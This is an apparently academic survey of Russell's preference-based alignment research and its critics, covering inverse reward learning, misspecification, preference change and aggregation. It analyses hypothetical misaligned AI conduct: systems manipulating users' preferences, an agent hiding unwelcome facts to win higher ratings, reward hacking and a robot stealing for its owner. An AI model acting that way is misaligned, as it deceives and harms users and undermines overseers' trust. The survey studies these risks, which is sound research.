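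Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by preferring rewards that make the observed actions much better than the next best ones, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These rules are sensible, but they don't guarantee that the chosen reward is what the person wants. More evidence can help. If a machine could watch a perfectly rational person in every possible environment, only the harmless ambiguity would remain. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also shows how to resolve the ambiguity for people whose choices contain a particular, mathematically convenient kind of randomness.

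### Preferences or mistakes?

Watching people in more situations helps much less if they make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagined a machine given a complete description of what a person would do in every situation. The machine still has to split this behaviour into a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and errors. The two fit her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

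Every reward function is compatible with a given policy π under some planner, because a planner can produce π whatever the reward is.

Consider a chess player who gives away her queen. A machine might weigh up three explanations, with these probabilities before and after it sees the move:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of this move | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to win but sometimes errs | 98% | 5% | 84% |
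| She wants to lose and plays accordingly | 1% | 90% | 15% |
| She wants to lose but chooses backwards, playing as if she wanted to win | 1% | 5% | 1% |

If she then plays a series of strong moves, the machine can soon dismiss the idea that she is losing on purpose. But it can never tell from her moves whether she is the backwards player, who makes every move with the same probability as the player who wants to win. The odds between those two explanations stay at 98 to 1, a ratio that comes entirely from the probabilities the designer put in. A machine whose designer assumed that players never err would do worse, since it would take the lost queen as proof that she wanted to lose.

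Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's whole policy. Three absurd pairs contain hardly anything else:

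- She wants nothing, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does at each moment, and always fails.

An explanation that people would accept takes a longer program, because it must also record how biased a person is and in which situations. In one well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. Armstrong and Mindermann could only argue informally that reasonable explanations are longer, since nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". They had firmer support for their other result, that opposite explanations can be almost equally long. Two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner,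 are enough to turn a program for "wants to win and usually plays well" into one for "wants to lose and chooses backwards".

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example less far-fetched than a complete reversal. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. Her call could mean that she wants his money and expects to win because of her cards, or that she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and expects to lose because of his confidence. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which, but only after working out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

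### Is psychology enough?

Russell answered this argument in his 2019 podcast interview. He agreed that Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game of chess he played, but chosen so badly that he kept finding the best move. Kasparov's delight at winning would then have been another mistake. Philosophers know this puzzle from Donald Davidson's work on "radical interpretation". Russell thinks explaining Kasparov's play this way makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time he could checkmate in one move, nobody would say he wanted to win.

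Russell therefore proposes an assumption of "minimal rationality", that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money. A machine can start from such cases and use psychology to interpret harder ones. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo because he couldn't calculate the winning ones. Psychologists can study these limits on human calculation, as well as how commitments narrow people's options. Russell did not start trading shares during the interview because he had agreed to talk and was not considering anything else, so a machine could infer little from this about his views on shares.

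Assuming minimal rationality rules out the backwards chess player, because someone who wanted to lose would resign rather than keep delivering an obvious checkmate. It is also the kind of "normative assumption" that Armstrong and Mindermann said a machine would need. They reasoned that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's wants and mistakes. Russell thought the disagreement was mainly one of emphasis. They agree on the logical point, and Russell has the stronger argument on the practical one, because a machine doesn't have to take seriously every explanation that fits a person's behavior.

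Many important choices don't clearly show what a person wants, though. Suppose a woman of 30 saves nothing for her retirement. She may care little about her old age, lack the willpower to save, or misjudge how savings grow. Psychologists could show her the calculation or offer to deduct the money automatically. If she then saved more, most people would conclude that she had wanted to all along. But they would be assuming that the choice she made with help is better evidence of what she wants than those she made without it, and the experiment cannot justify that assumption.

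People sometimes disagree about such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Psychologists can record and predict these judgements, but designers still have to decide which departures from rationality count as mistakes. Russell's reply therefore makes the inference possible, but science alone can't settle it.

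### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from a machine's model of human choice before the machine learns the wrong reward. If the machine assumes that people choose perfectly, any departure can lead it to the wrong reward. Assuming that people are noisily rational is safer, because the machine will then learn a reward that recommends the right policy as long as a person chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation, however odd her errors are.

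That still excludes many ordinary failings, such as usually having a second drink despite preferring not to. The guarantee also covers only the best policy. A machine often has to compare other plans because the best one is unavailable. For those comparisons, the noisily rational model tolerates an error only in β, which measures how reliably the person chooses. None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount rate γ or in the machine's assumptions about what each action leads to.

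Skalse and Abate had required the learned reward to be exactly right in these respects, and they supposed that a slightly wrong discount rate would cause only slight trouble. Two years later, their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that it can cause much more. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. Under the standard models, any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the learned reward a very large distance, 0.5 or more, from the true one.

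Suppose a woman gives next year's rewards 95% of the weight of this year's. For her, a loss of 950 points now and a gain of 1,000 next year cancel out, so her choices do not reveal whether an action brings both or neither. If the machine assumes she uses 96%, it values the pair at 10 points and has to infer a 10-point drawback that does not exist to explain her indifference. The amounts that cancel can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be too.

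Small errors about the world can do similar damage. Suppose a driver avoids a short road that would save her 9 points because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood that would lose her 10,000. The average loss from floods is 10 points, so she is right to avoid the road. A machine that puts the chance of a flood at zero is wrong by only a thousandth, but it will conclude that she finds the road unpleasant and learn nothing about how much she minds floods.

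Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the record of someone's behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. If a person picks one pension fund 51% of the time and another 49%, a shift of two percentage points makes the second fund look better. Such an error can be serious, because people also choose almost at random when they cannot tell which option is better, even though a great deal of money may depend on it. The noisily rational model implies that they do so only when little is at stake, in which case the error wouldn't matter much.

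These theorems describe the worst case, not how often it occurs. A designer who knew that rewards take a simple form could rule out some of the troublesome ones, provided the true reward was not among them. The results still weaken Russell's reply, because a nearly correct model of human psychology does not ensure that the preferences inferred from it are nearly correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that psychology can make the models steadily more accurate but holds that no realistic model will ever be free of error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) suggests using learned rewards to help a machine learn how to act, rather than as targets for it to maximise.

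### Treating a written objective as evidence

People also reveal their preferences when they write down an objective for a machine. Under the standard model, the machine takes this objective as the definition of what to do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, including Russell, proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that the machine should instead treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

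They assume that a designer tends to write objectives that work well where she tests them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the true reward the robot would earn in the test environment if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. In one approximation, it works out what the written reward would make it do in the test environment, then treats that behaviour as an expert's demonstration. The higher the designer's assumed skill, the more such demonstrations the robot counts.

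In the experiment, a designer wants a robot to cross a grid to a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She writes an objective for the robot and tests it on maps that are 70% dirt and 30% grass, forgetting that lava exists. The robot then has to cross maps that are 5% lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the robot can infer that the objective gives it no information about lava.

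Knowing this is not enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose it considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely scores for crossing a patch of lava, and going round the lava loses 2 points. The average score for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximised the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst score among those it considered likely, so it went round.

They compared it with a robot that took the objective literally. Their robot entered the lava less often, even when it had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw sensor readings. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, because it headed for places where both sensors agreed. Both robots did worse when the designer's objective depended on a program that first classified the terrain as dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes misclassified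 lava as the target.

This method avoids many of the problems of interpreting everyday behaviour, because it is easier to believe that an engineer's objective works where she tested it than that people live their lives rationally. But it still depends on an assumption about her competence, and the follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that she must implicitly know the true reward. In the lava experiment, the researchers set the written objectives themselves or picked them at random, so they did not test the mistakes real designers make. A robot that plans for the worst would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential.

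The idea also applies to the instructions people give AI agents. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a "lossy projection" of what the user intends, because it omits some requirements and the alternatives the user has already rejected. An agent can follow the prompt exactly and still defeat its purpose. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does not try to infer the true objective. It trains a system against every reward that correlates closely enough with the true one, so that the system does not depend on the quirks of any single reward.

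### How many parts have to be right?

Alex Turner, a researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre, reviewed the book in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*. He admired it but objected that Russell's approach needs "component after component" to be right enough. A machine has to model people's mistakes and beliefs while learning their preferences, and a flaw in any of these models can lead it to learn the wrong preferences. If five components each had an independent 90% chance of being good enough, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were.

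Turner's main example is an easily overlooked component, the one that finds the person whose preferences the machine is supposed to learn. Training will improve the machine's model of the world, because a better model makes better predictions, but the model may not represent "this person" in a form its designers can identify in advance. If they point the machine to something slightly different, it will learn the "preferences" of that thing instead.

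He preferred an agent that predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. He expected errors in these predictions to make the agent less useful, but not to turn it against people. Commenters replied that this agent would also need a model of the person and of what counts as long thought. One added that the agent would have a reason to hide unwelcome facts if people would rate it more highly for doing so. Turner answered that what mattered was how badly each design fails when a part is wrong.

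Later results on slightly wrong models support Turner's worry about Russell's approach, but they do not show that his alternative is safer. People can also make mistakes when they rate actions. Turner was responding to a book for general readers, and he acknowledged that Russell might have technical answers it left out. His objection is strongest against a machine that infers a reward once and then pursues it relentlessly. It is weaker against one that keeps considering several possible rewards, avoids irreversible actions and continues to accept correction.

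### When preferences change

All these methods assume that people have settled preferences for a machine to find. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and months later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, again including Russell, asked which of her preferences the assistant should serve, especially if it helped to change them.

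In their model, the reward parameter θ has a value θₜ at each step, which the machine's actions can change. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first is worth −100 to him because he dislikes them, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three in a row total +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks optimize roughly this objective.

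Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a class of simple cases, a machine that plans far enough ahead will change someone's preferences if the change is permanent and makes the person easier to satisfy on average. Planning only one step ahead does not fully solve this problem, because a system that optimizes only for the next click may choose clickbait, which gradually destroys users' trust. A system that planned further ahead would have a reason to avoid clickbait.

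They compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine makes people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The machine may use any influence that leaves them content |
| The person's at the start | They cannot change their mind |
| The person's, as it would have developed without the machine | The machine cannot help them improve on that development |
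| The person's at each moment, if the machine leaves their preferences alone | The machine can often do nothing useful |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | The machine is less capable and can still choose clickbait |
| A single "correct" set of preferences | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Every possible version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the machine | The machine may have to do nothing |

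A machine that serves people's initial preferences has no incentive to change them, but it can still reinforce harmful preferences or make people miserable. A therapy chatbot that learned its client's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking would go on encouraging those ways of thinking. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

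Armstrong and Mindermann had found a related danger in machines that are uncertain about preferences. Suppose a machine can satisfy 50 out of 100 of a woman's present preferences. It could also manipulate her into wanting something it can supply perfectly, which would lower that score to 49.8. If the machine gives even a 1% chance that her new wants would be her real preferences after the manipulation, its expected score from manipulating her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8, or about 50.3. This is more than the 50 it would get otherwise, so the machine gains by manipulating her even though it is 99% sure that this would override what she really wants.

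Observing people more often does not necessarily correct such a mistake. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and a machine that relies on his behaviour will treat this as confirmation. Even perfect information about what Bob wants before and after the change would not settle which set of preferences the machine should serve. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective can settle this for every case. They point out that people usually help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing preferences, and they hope designers can build machines that make similarly acceptable compromises.

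## Are preferences the right target, and whose should count?

Even if a machine could read people's preferences without error, that would not settle whether it should act on them, because people want some things that hurt them and others that hurt their neighbours. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, pointed out that researchers who wrote about alignment had quite different goals in mind, and he distinguished six of them.

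| Goal | What the machine does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take them too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | The intention may be foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose badly, and some want little because they have had little |
| Informed preferences | What they would want if rational and informed | They might still want to harm themselves or others |
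| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | It may be wrong, as stealing is |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree, and somebody has to choose |

Gabriel favoured values because they can combine the other goals. For example, a machine might follow a person's directions unless doing so would harm someone else. Values can also cover animals, the natural world and people not yet born. He thought no method of learning from behaviour could remove the need for moral judgement, because how people act does not determine how they ought to act.

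*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Russell among those who want to align machines with preferences, and Gabriel cites assistance games as an example of serving revealed preferences. This describes Russell's method better than his aim, which is closer to satisfying informed preferences. In his thought experiment with two films, people choose between whole lives they have seen in detail, and their everyday behaviour is only evidence of what they would choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough, and Russell could agree without changing his theory.

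Russell would still face the objection to informed preferences. Gabriel's example is someone who devotes their life to counting blades of grass and neglects their health and friends. Russell's machine would help with the counting if the person still wanted to do it after seeing the alternatives. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences is the right target can reply that nobody else has the authority to overrule such a person. Gabriel acknowledges that philosophers disagree about which aims are rational, so a machine that rejected some aims as worthless would be enforcing a disputed theory.

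His own target is hard to put into practice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls his definition of values vague and proposes defining them as the criteria that people use in making choices and care about for their own sake. Preferences could then follow from values, and a machine with information about a person's values would be better at predicting what they would want in a new situation.

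### Does it matter how people get what they want?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Tasioulas (2022) rejects preferences as the ultimate standard. He objects that they may be prejudiced, misinformed or adapted to oppression, and that ethics has to ask what people should prefer. He wants an ethics with many distinct values, in which how a decision is made matters as well as its result. For example, a robot judge might pass less biased sentences than a human one, but the defendant would lose the experience of answering to a fellow citizen. He also thinks a good life consists in taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government that made everyone content by putting a happiness drug in the water would not be giving them good lives.

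Russell's definition of preferences is broad enough to include much of this. A future in which people judge one another differs from one in which machines do, and a person can prefer the first even if the sentences handed down are the same. Most people would presumably refuse the drug if they saw both lives on film. A machine that counted only the sentences or the contentment would get their preferences wrong.

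This reply makes the value of human judges depend on people wanting them. If people gradually stopped caring who judged them, Tasioulas could still say they had lost something, while a preferentist would need to appeal to what they used to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty about AI systems that change what people want. A system can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their choices or by having shaped those preferences.

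Tasioulas also complains that Russell hardly notices how disputed his moral theory is. That is somewhat unfair, since Russell discusses population size, uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and how to compare one person's well-being with another's. But most of these are problems about how to add up well-being, and Tasioulas doubts that adding it up is the right approach.

### What if somebody has no utility function?

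In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify four assumptions behind preferentism: that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function; that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility; that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and that a machine serving many should satisfy their combined preferences. They dispute all four. Their case against the first two begins with choices that people cannot settle.

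Suppose a woman has no preference between a democracy where she would risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. If she valued them equally, an extra $100 a year in the secure country would make her choose it. If she still cannot choose, no utility function can represent her preferences. Giving both countries the same utility would make the $100 decisive, and giving them different utilities would mean that she already had a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

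One traditional argument holds that gaps in preferences are irrational because other people can exploit them. The woman might exchange the secure country with the $100 for the democracy, since she prefers neither, and then exchange the democracy for the secure country without the $100, losing $100 for nothing. But she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already given up. She would then refuse the second exchange, and her preferences could stay incomplete.

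In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies this point to Russell. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he is right, the robot in an assistance game is trying to estimate a "true utility function" that does not exist. The robot can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not the possibility that she has none.

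A designer could give the robot one by letting it consider sets of utility functions. Suppose the woman scores the democracy 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and the secure country 3 for freedom and 8 for security. She finds any weight on freedom between 40% and 60% reasonable, with the rest on security.

| Country | 40% weight on freedom | 60% weight on freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
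| Secure country (3, 8) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Third country (2, 7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The robot can rule out the third country because it is worse than the secure one at every weight. It should leave the remaining choice to her. This change keeps Russell's uncertainty and deference but drops the assumption of a single utility function.

Spizzirri anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that the machine must still choose when it acts, and that it can do so only by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person every time, which would take too long. This is less of a problem for a personal assistant. It can pick either of two equally defensible soups and ask about the few choices its user wants to make personally, as human advisers do. The objection is much stronger for his example of a system that moderates online content. Such a system must repeatedly weigh free expression against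 safety, and its decisions affect people who would choose different weights.

Spizzirri combines this argument with two others, that records of behaviour cannot establish what anyone ought to do and that AI changes the world to which people's values apply. For instance, "consent" might mean explicit approval when designers train an assistant, but approval is less reassuring once the assistant has learned to win its users' trust. A specification falls into the "trap" when it stops changing in response to such developments. Spizzirri calls Russell's approach a genuine improvement because the machine accepts correction, but notes that it still interprets every correction within a fixed kind of model. He would prefer systems whose values develop through continuing interaction, and leaves open whether anyone can build them.

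### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each system standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. It should not assume that it knows what its user wants, push the user towards one side of a hard choice, or manipulate the user's values. It should refuse to help anyone hurt others. Preferences remain useful as evidence of people's values, and the researchers accept that a single score is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries.

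They worry more about an assistant that works across many tasks and adds up its scores. If it expects 10 points for planning a holiday and 4 for completing a tax return, it gains 6 points by persuading its user to plan the holiday instead of doing the tax return. They propose an assistant that ranks ways of doing each task but has no preference between the tasks. It would then have no reason to steer the user towards either, though they do not yet know how to build such preferences into large systems.

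The best preferentist reply is that standards can be incomplete, just as objectives can. A car that never crosses a solid line may hit a child who runs into the road. Deciding when an exception is justified requires understanding the rule's purpose, and therefore what people care about. A person choosing between two versions of a rule will also want to know how each would affect people. But standards have a practical advantage that this reply doesn't address, since a machine can follow a rule against fraud without first estimating everyone's utility. The two approaches are also closer than the label "preferentist" suggests, because the duty not to assume that one knows what the user wants is almost a restatement of Russell's second principle.

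The philosopher Travis LaCroix moves further from Russell in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025). Nyrup (2026) explains in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* that LaCroix models alignment on the principal–agent problem. When a person delegates a task to an AI system, things can go wrong because the system's objective is a poor substitute for what the person wants, because the person lacks information about the system, or because several people with different aims depend on it. This definition applies to biased or opaque systems already in use and requires no assumptions about superintelligence.

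Nyrup accepts the part about objectives, which is close to Russell's own diagnosis. He is less convinced by the analogy about information, because an employee usually knows more about their own abilities than the employer does, whereas an AI system may have no information about its own. He also thinks LaCroix applies the idea of delegation too broadly, because if a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, part of the injustice is that she had no share in delegating anything.

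Russell's first principle handles this case better than LaCroix's definition. A machine that ordered the chips would have to consider the child's preferences because its decision affected her, whether or not she had ever used a computer. But people can apply LaCroix's remedies, which include regulation and democratic participation, to companies now, before anyone has built a machine that follows Russell's principles.

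### A loyal robot and an impartial one

A machine that has to consider more than one person needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Russell begins with Harriet, who owns a robot called Robbie. If Robbie serves only Harriet and she cares nothing for others, he may steal from online bank accounts for her. Making her legally liable would give him a reason to avoid detection. Even if the law prevented outright crimes, he would still jump queues and find legal loopholes, which would become intolerable if millions of robots did it.

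In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has such a robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and discourage it, much as people do now. This would probably stop a good deal of theft, but it would do less about loopholes, because the other robots would be looking for them too.

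Russell then considers the opposite design. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and Robbie tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help no one. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some special loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her for the time he spends helping others, and robots could coordinate so that they don't all leave for Somalia at once.

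Hanson points out that any extra loyalty to the owner could bring back the stealing. Suppose a theft would give Harriet 8 points and take 10 from the victim. An impartial robot would refuse, because the total would fall by 2. A robot that counted Harriet's points twice would calculate a gain of 16 − 10 = 6 and steal. Any weight above 1.25 on her points would have the same result. Robbie could count the wider damage that theft does to trust, but a firm rule against stealing would be simpler and more reliable. This favours the approach of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose assistant could give its owner's dinner priority but still be forbidden to steal from the neighbours.

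### Kindness, malice and envy

People also have preferences about one another. Russell represents this with "caring factors". Let a be Alice's own well-being and b be Bob's, leaving aside how each feels about the other. Their utilities are

Alice: a + C_AB × b

Bob: b + C_BA × a

where C_AB measures how much Alice cares about Bob, and C_BA how much he cares about her. A robot that maximises the sum of the two utilities is maximising

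(1 + C_BA) × a + (1 + C_AB) × b

Alice's well-being therefore counts for more when Bob is kind to her. Suppose the robot has 13 hours to divide between them, and each person's well-being is the square root of the hours they receive, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. If Alice is selfish (C_AB = 0) and Bob is fairly kind (C_BA = 0.5), the robot does best to give Alice 9 hours and Bob 4, which makes her well-being 3 and his 2.

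Russell admits that this may look unfair, but says Bob would be at peace with it and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. In this example, however, Bob would benefit from a transfer. His utility is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and an equal split would raise it to about 3.8. The robot refuses because Alice would lose more than Bob gained. Bob would end up with less because he is kind, so the complaint about unfairness is stronger than Russell allows.

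A negative caring factor represents malice and helps to explain an objection from Tasioulas, who asks why a preference-maximiser would not feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators enjoyed it. If each spectator has a caring factor of −0.001 towards a victim, the victim's well-being has a weight of 1 − 0.001n, where n is the number of spectators. With more than 1,000 spectators the weight is negative, and the robot would increase the total by harming the victim.

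Harsanyi, whose utilitarianism Russell draws on, wanted to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell agrees. Setting every negative factor to zero restores the victim's full weight. But some spectators may enjoy the spectacle without caring whether anyone suffers, and a large enough crowd of them could still outweigh him. A preferentist can reply that people also dislike living in a society that might sacrifice them, and counting that preference would often change the result. A right not to be killed for entertainment would protect the victim whatever the result, so Tasioulas has the stronger argument on this point.

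Envy and pride are much more common than sadism and have a similar effect, since an envious person gains when someone else loses. Russell repeats a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a Bangladeshi farmer who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Less extreme cases involve "positional goods", such as an expensive car or an Olympic medal. People value these partly because others do not have them, so a machine cannot satisfy everyone's desire for them.

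In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell put pride and envy with sadism among the preferences to "zero out". He is more cautious in the book, because they may be essential to people's self-esteem and are hard to separate from a lack of kindness. Imagine that Bob has a caring factor of 0.5, but also loses 0.3 points for every point by which Alice is ahead of him and gains 0.3 for every point by which she is behind. His utility is

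b + 0.5a − 0.3(a − b) = 1.3b + 0.2a

He would make the same choices as a man with no envy and a caring factor of about 0.15. If the robot removed the envy, it would treat these two men very differently, although it could not distinguish them by their choices between such outcomes.

### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, provides the main technical argument for maximising a sum. Assume that every person and the machine satisfy the usual conditions for maximising expected utility, and that they agree on the probabilities. Assume also that if everybody prefers one option to another, the machine does too. The machine's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

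U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

A small example shows why other rules fail. Alice and Bob ask a machine to decide how to use a plot of land.

| Use of the land | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum | Utility of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car park | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lawn | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Coin toss between playground and car park | 5 on average | 5 on average | 10 on average | 0 either way |

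A machine that scored each outcome by how the worse-off person fares would choose the lawn, even though Alice and Bob both prefer the coin toss, from which each expects 5 instead of 4. A machine that maximized a weighted sum couldn't overrule both of them like this, because an option that is better for everyone always has a higher sum.

An egalitarian might let the machine compare the average utilities of 5 and 5 and choose the coin toss because it is fair. The machine would then value the toss above either possible result, which no maximiser of expected utility can do. Someone who values fairness for its own sake can take this as a reason to reject the requirement to maximise expected utility, rather than give up fairness. The theorem depends on its assumptions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of them.

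It also leaves the weights open. If Alice's weight is slightly larger than Bob's, the machine builds the playground. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who had an equal chance of being any of the people involved. But equal weights mean little without a common scale. Multiplying all Bob's utilities by ten would not change any of his choices, even between gambles, yet the car park would then score 100 to the playground's 10. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utility monster" for someone who gets so much more out of everything that the sum always favours them.

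The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow doubted that anyone could compare different people's scales of preference. Russell is more hopeful. If Alice and Bob smile in the same way over a lollipop, and their brains respond alike, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand times more. A machine could also ask how many extra minutes each would wait in an airport for a lollipop. Their answers would rule out absurdly large differences, though a minute is worth more to someone about to miss a flight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept some comparisons, such as that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience in wearing a mask, but they hold that such a judgement needs a moral justification as well as a measurement.

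Another problem arises when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance of a wet summer and Bob thinks the chance is 20%. Both would be happy with a machine that served Alice if the summer was wet and Bob if it was dry, because each sees an 80% chance of being the one served. Critch, Russell and Desai worked out the general rule, under which the weight on each person's utility changes in proportion to the probability that person gave to what happened. After a wet summer, a machine that began with equal weights would count Alice's utility four times as heavily as Bob's. Both preferred this arrangement beforehand, but Bob may need help just as much after his prediction turns out to be wrong.

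Russell does not settle how many people there should be. A billion people with a utility of 100 each have less total utility than two billion with 51 each. Repeatedly trading average utility for a larger total leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell wants an answer before machines start proposing policies that affect population size, such as some responses to climate change.

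### When it pays to mislead the machine

In an ordinary assistance game, the human wants the robot to understand her preferences. But if the robot serves several people, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, examined this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Their robot maximises a combined measure, such as the sum of everyone's utilities, while each human maximises only their own utility.

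A thermostat could learn the temperature Alice and Bob each choose, then set the room to the average. Alice likes 20 degrees and Bob likes 24. If both are honest, the thermostat sets the room to 22. But if Alice pretends to like 16, it sets the room to 20, which is what she wants.

No rule removes this problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a rule involves no randomness and gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide. The adapted version applies when people care much more about what the robot does later than about what happens while they are teaching it.

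People have less reason to lie about their preferences when they have to live with the choices they demonstrate. Suppose Alice spends d days in the room at a temperature she chooses, and the thermostat then sets the temperature for D days. She loses one point a day for each degree away from 20. If she pretends to like 16, she loses 4d points while she is teaching the thermostat and saves 2D points afterwards. If Bob is honest, this lie benefits her only if the thermostat sets the temperature for more than twice as long as she does.

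Fickinger and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in a simulated grid world. A program acting for one human did best by demonstrating honestly when the other person's tastes were similar, but did better by taking a misleading path when they were opposed. The experiment shows that such a robot can be manipulated, but not how often real people would try to manipulate it. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) described a "collegial" way round Gibbard's theorem. If people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, they do best to work honestly, and their work reveals what they want. This approach suits colleagues who share a robot better than a public system whose users contribute almost nothing.

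Honest people's preferences can also be hard to combine, because their choices show what they prefer but not how strongly. Suppose two people value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. A has more supporters, but B has the higher total, 1.98 to 1.02. Comparing the totals this way assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, as they do in the model Fickinger and colleagues used.

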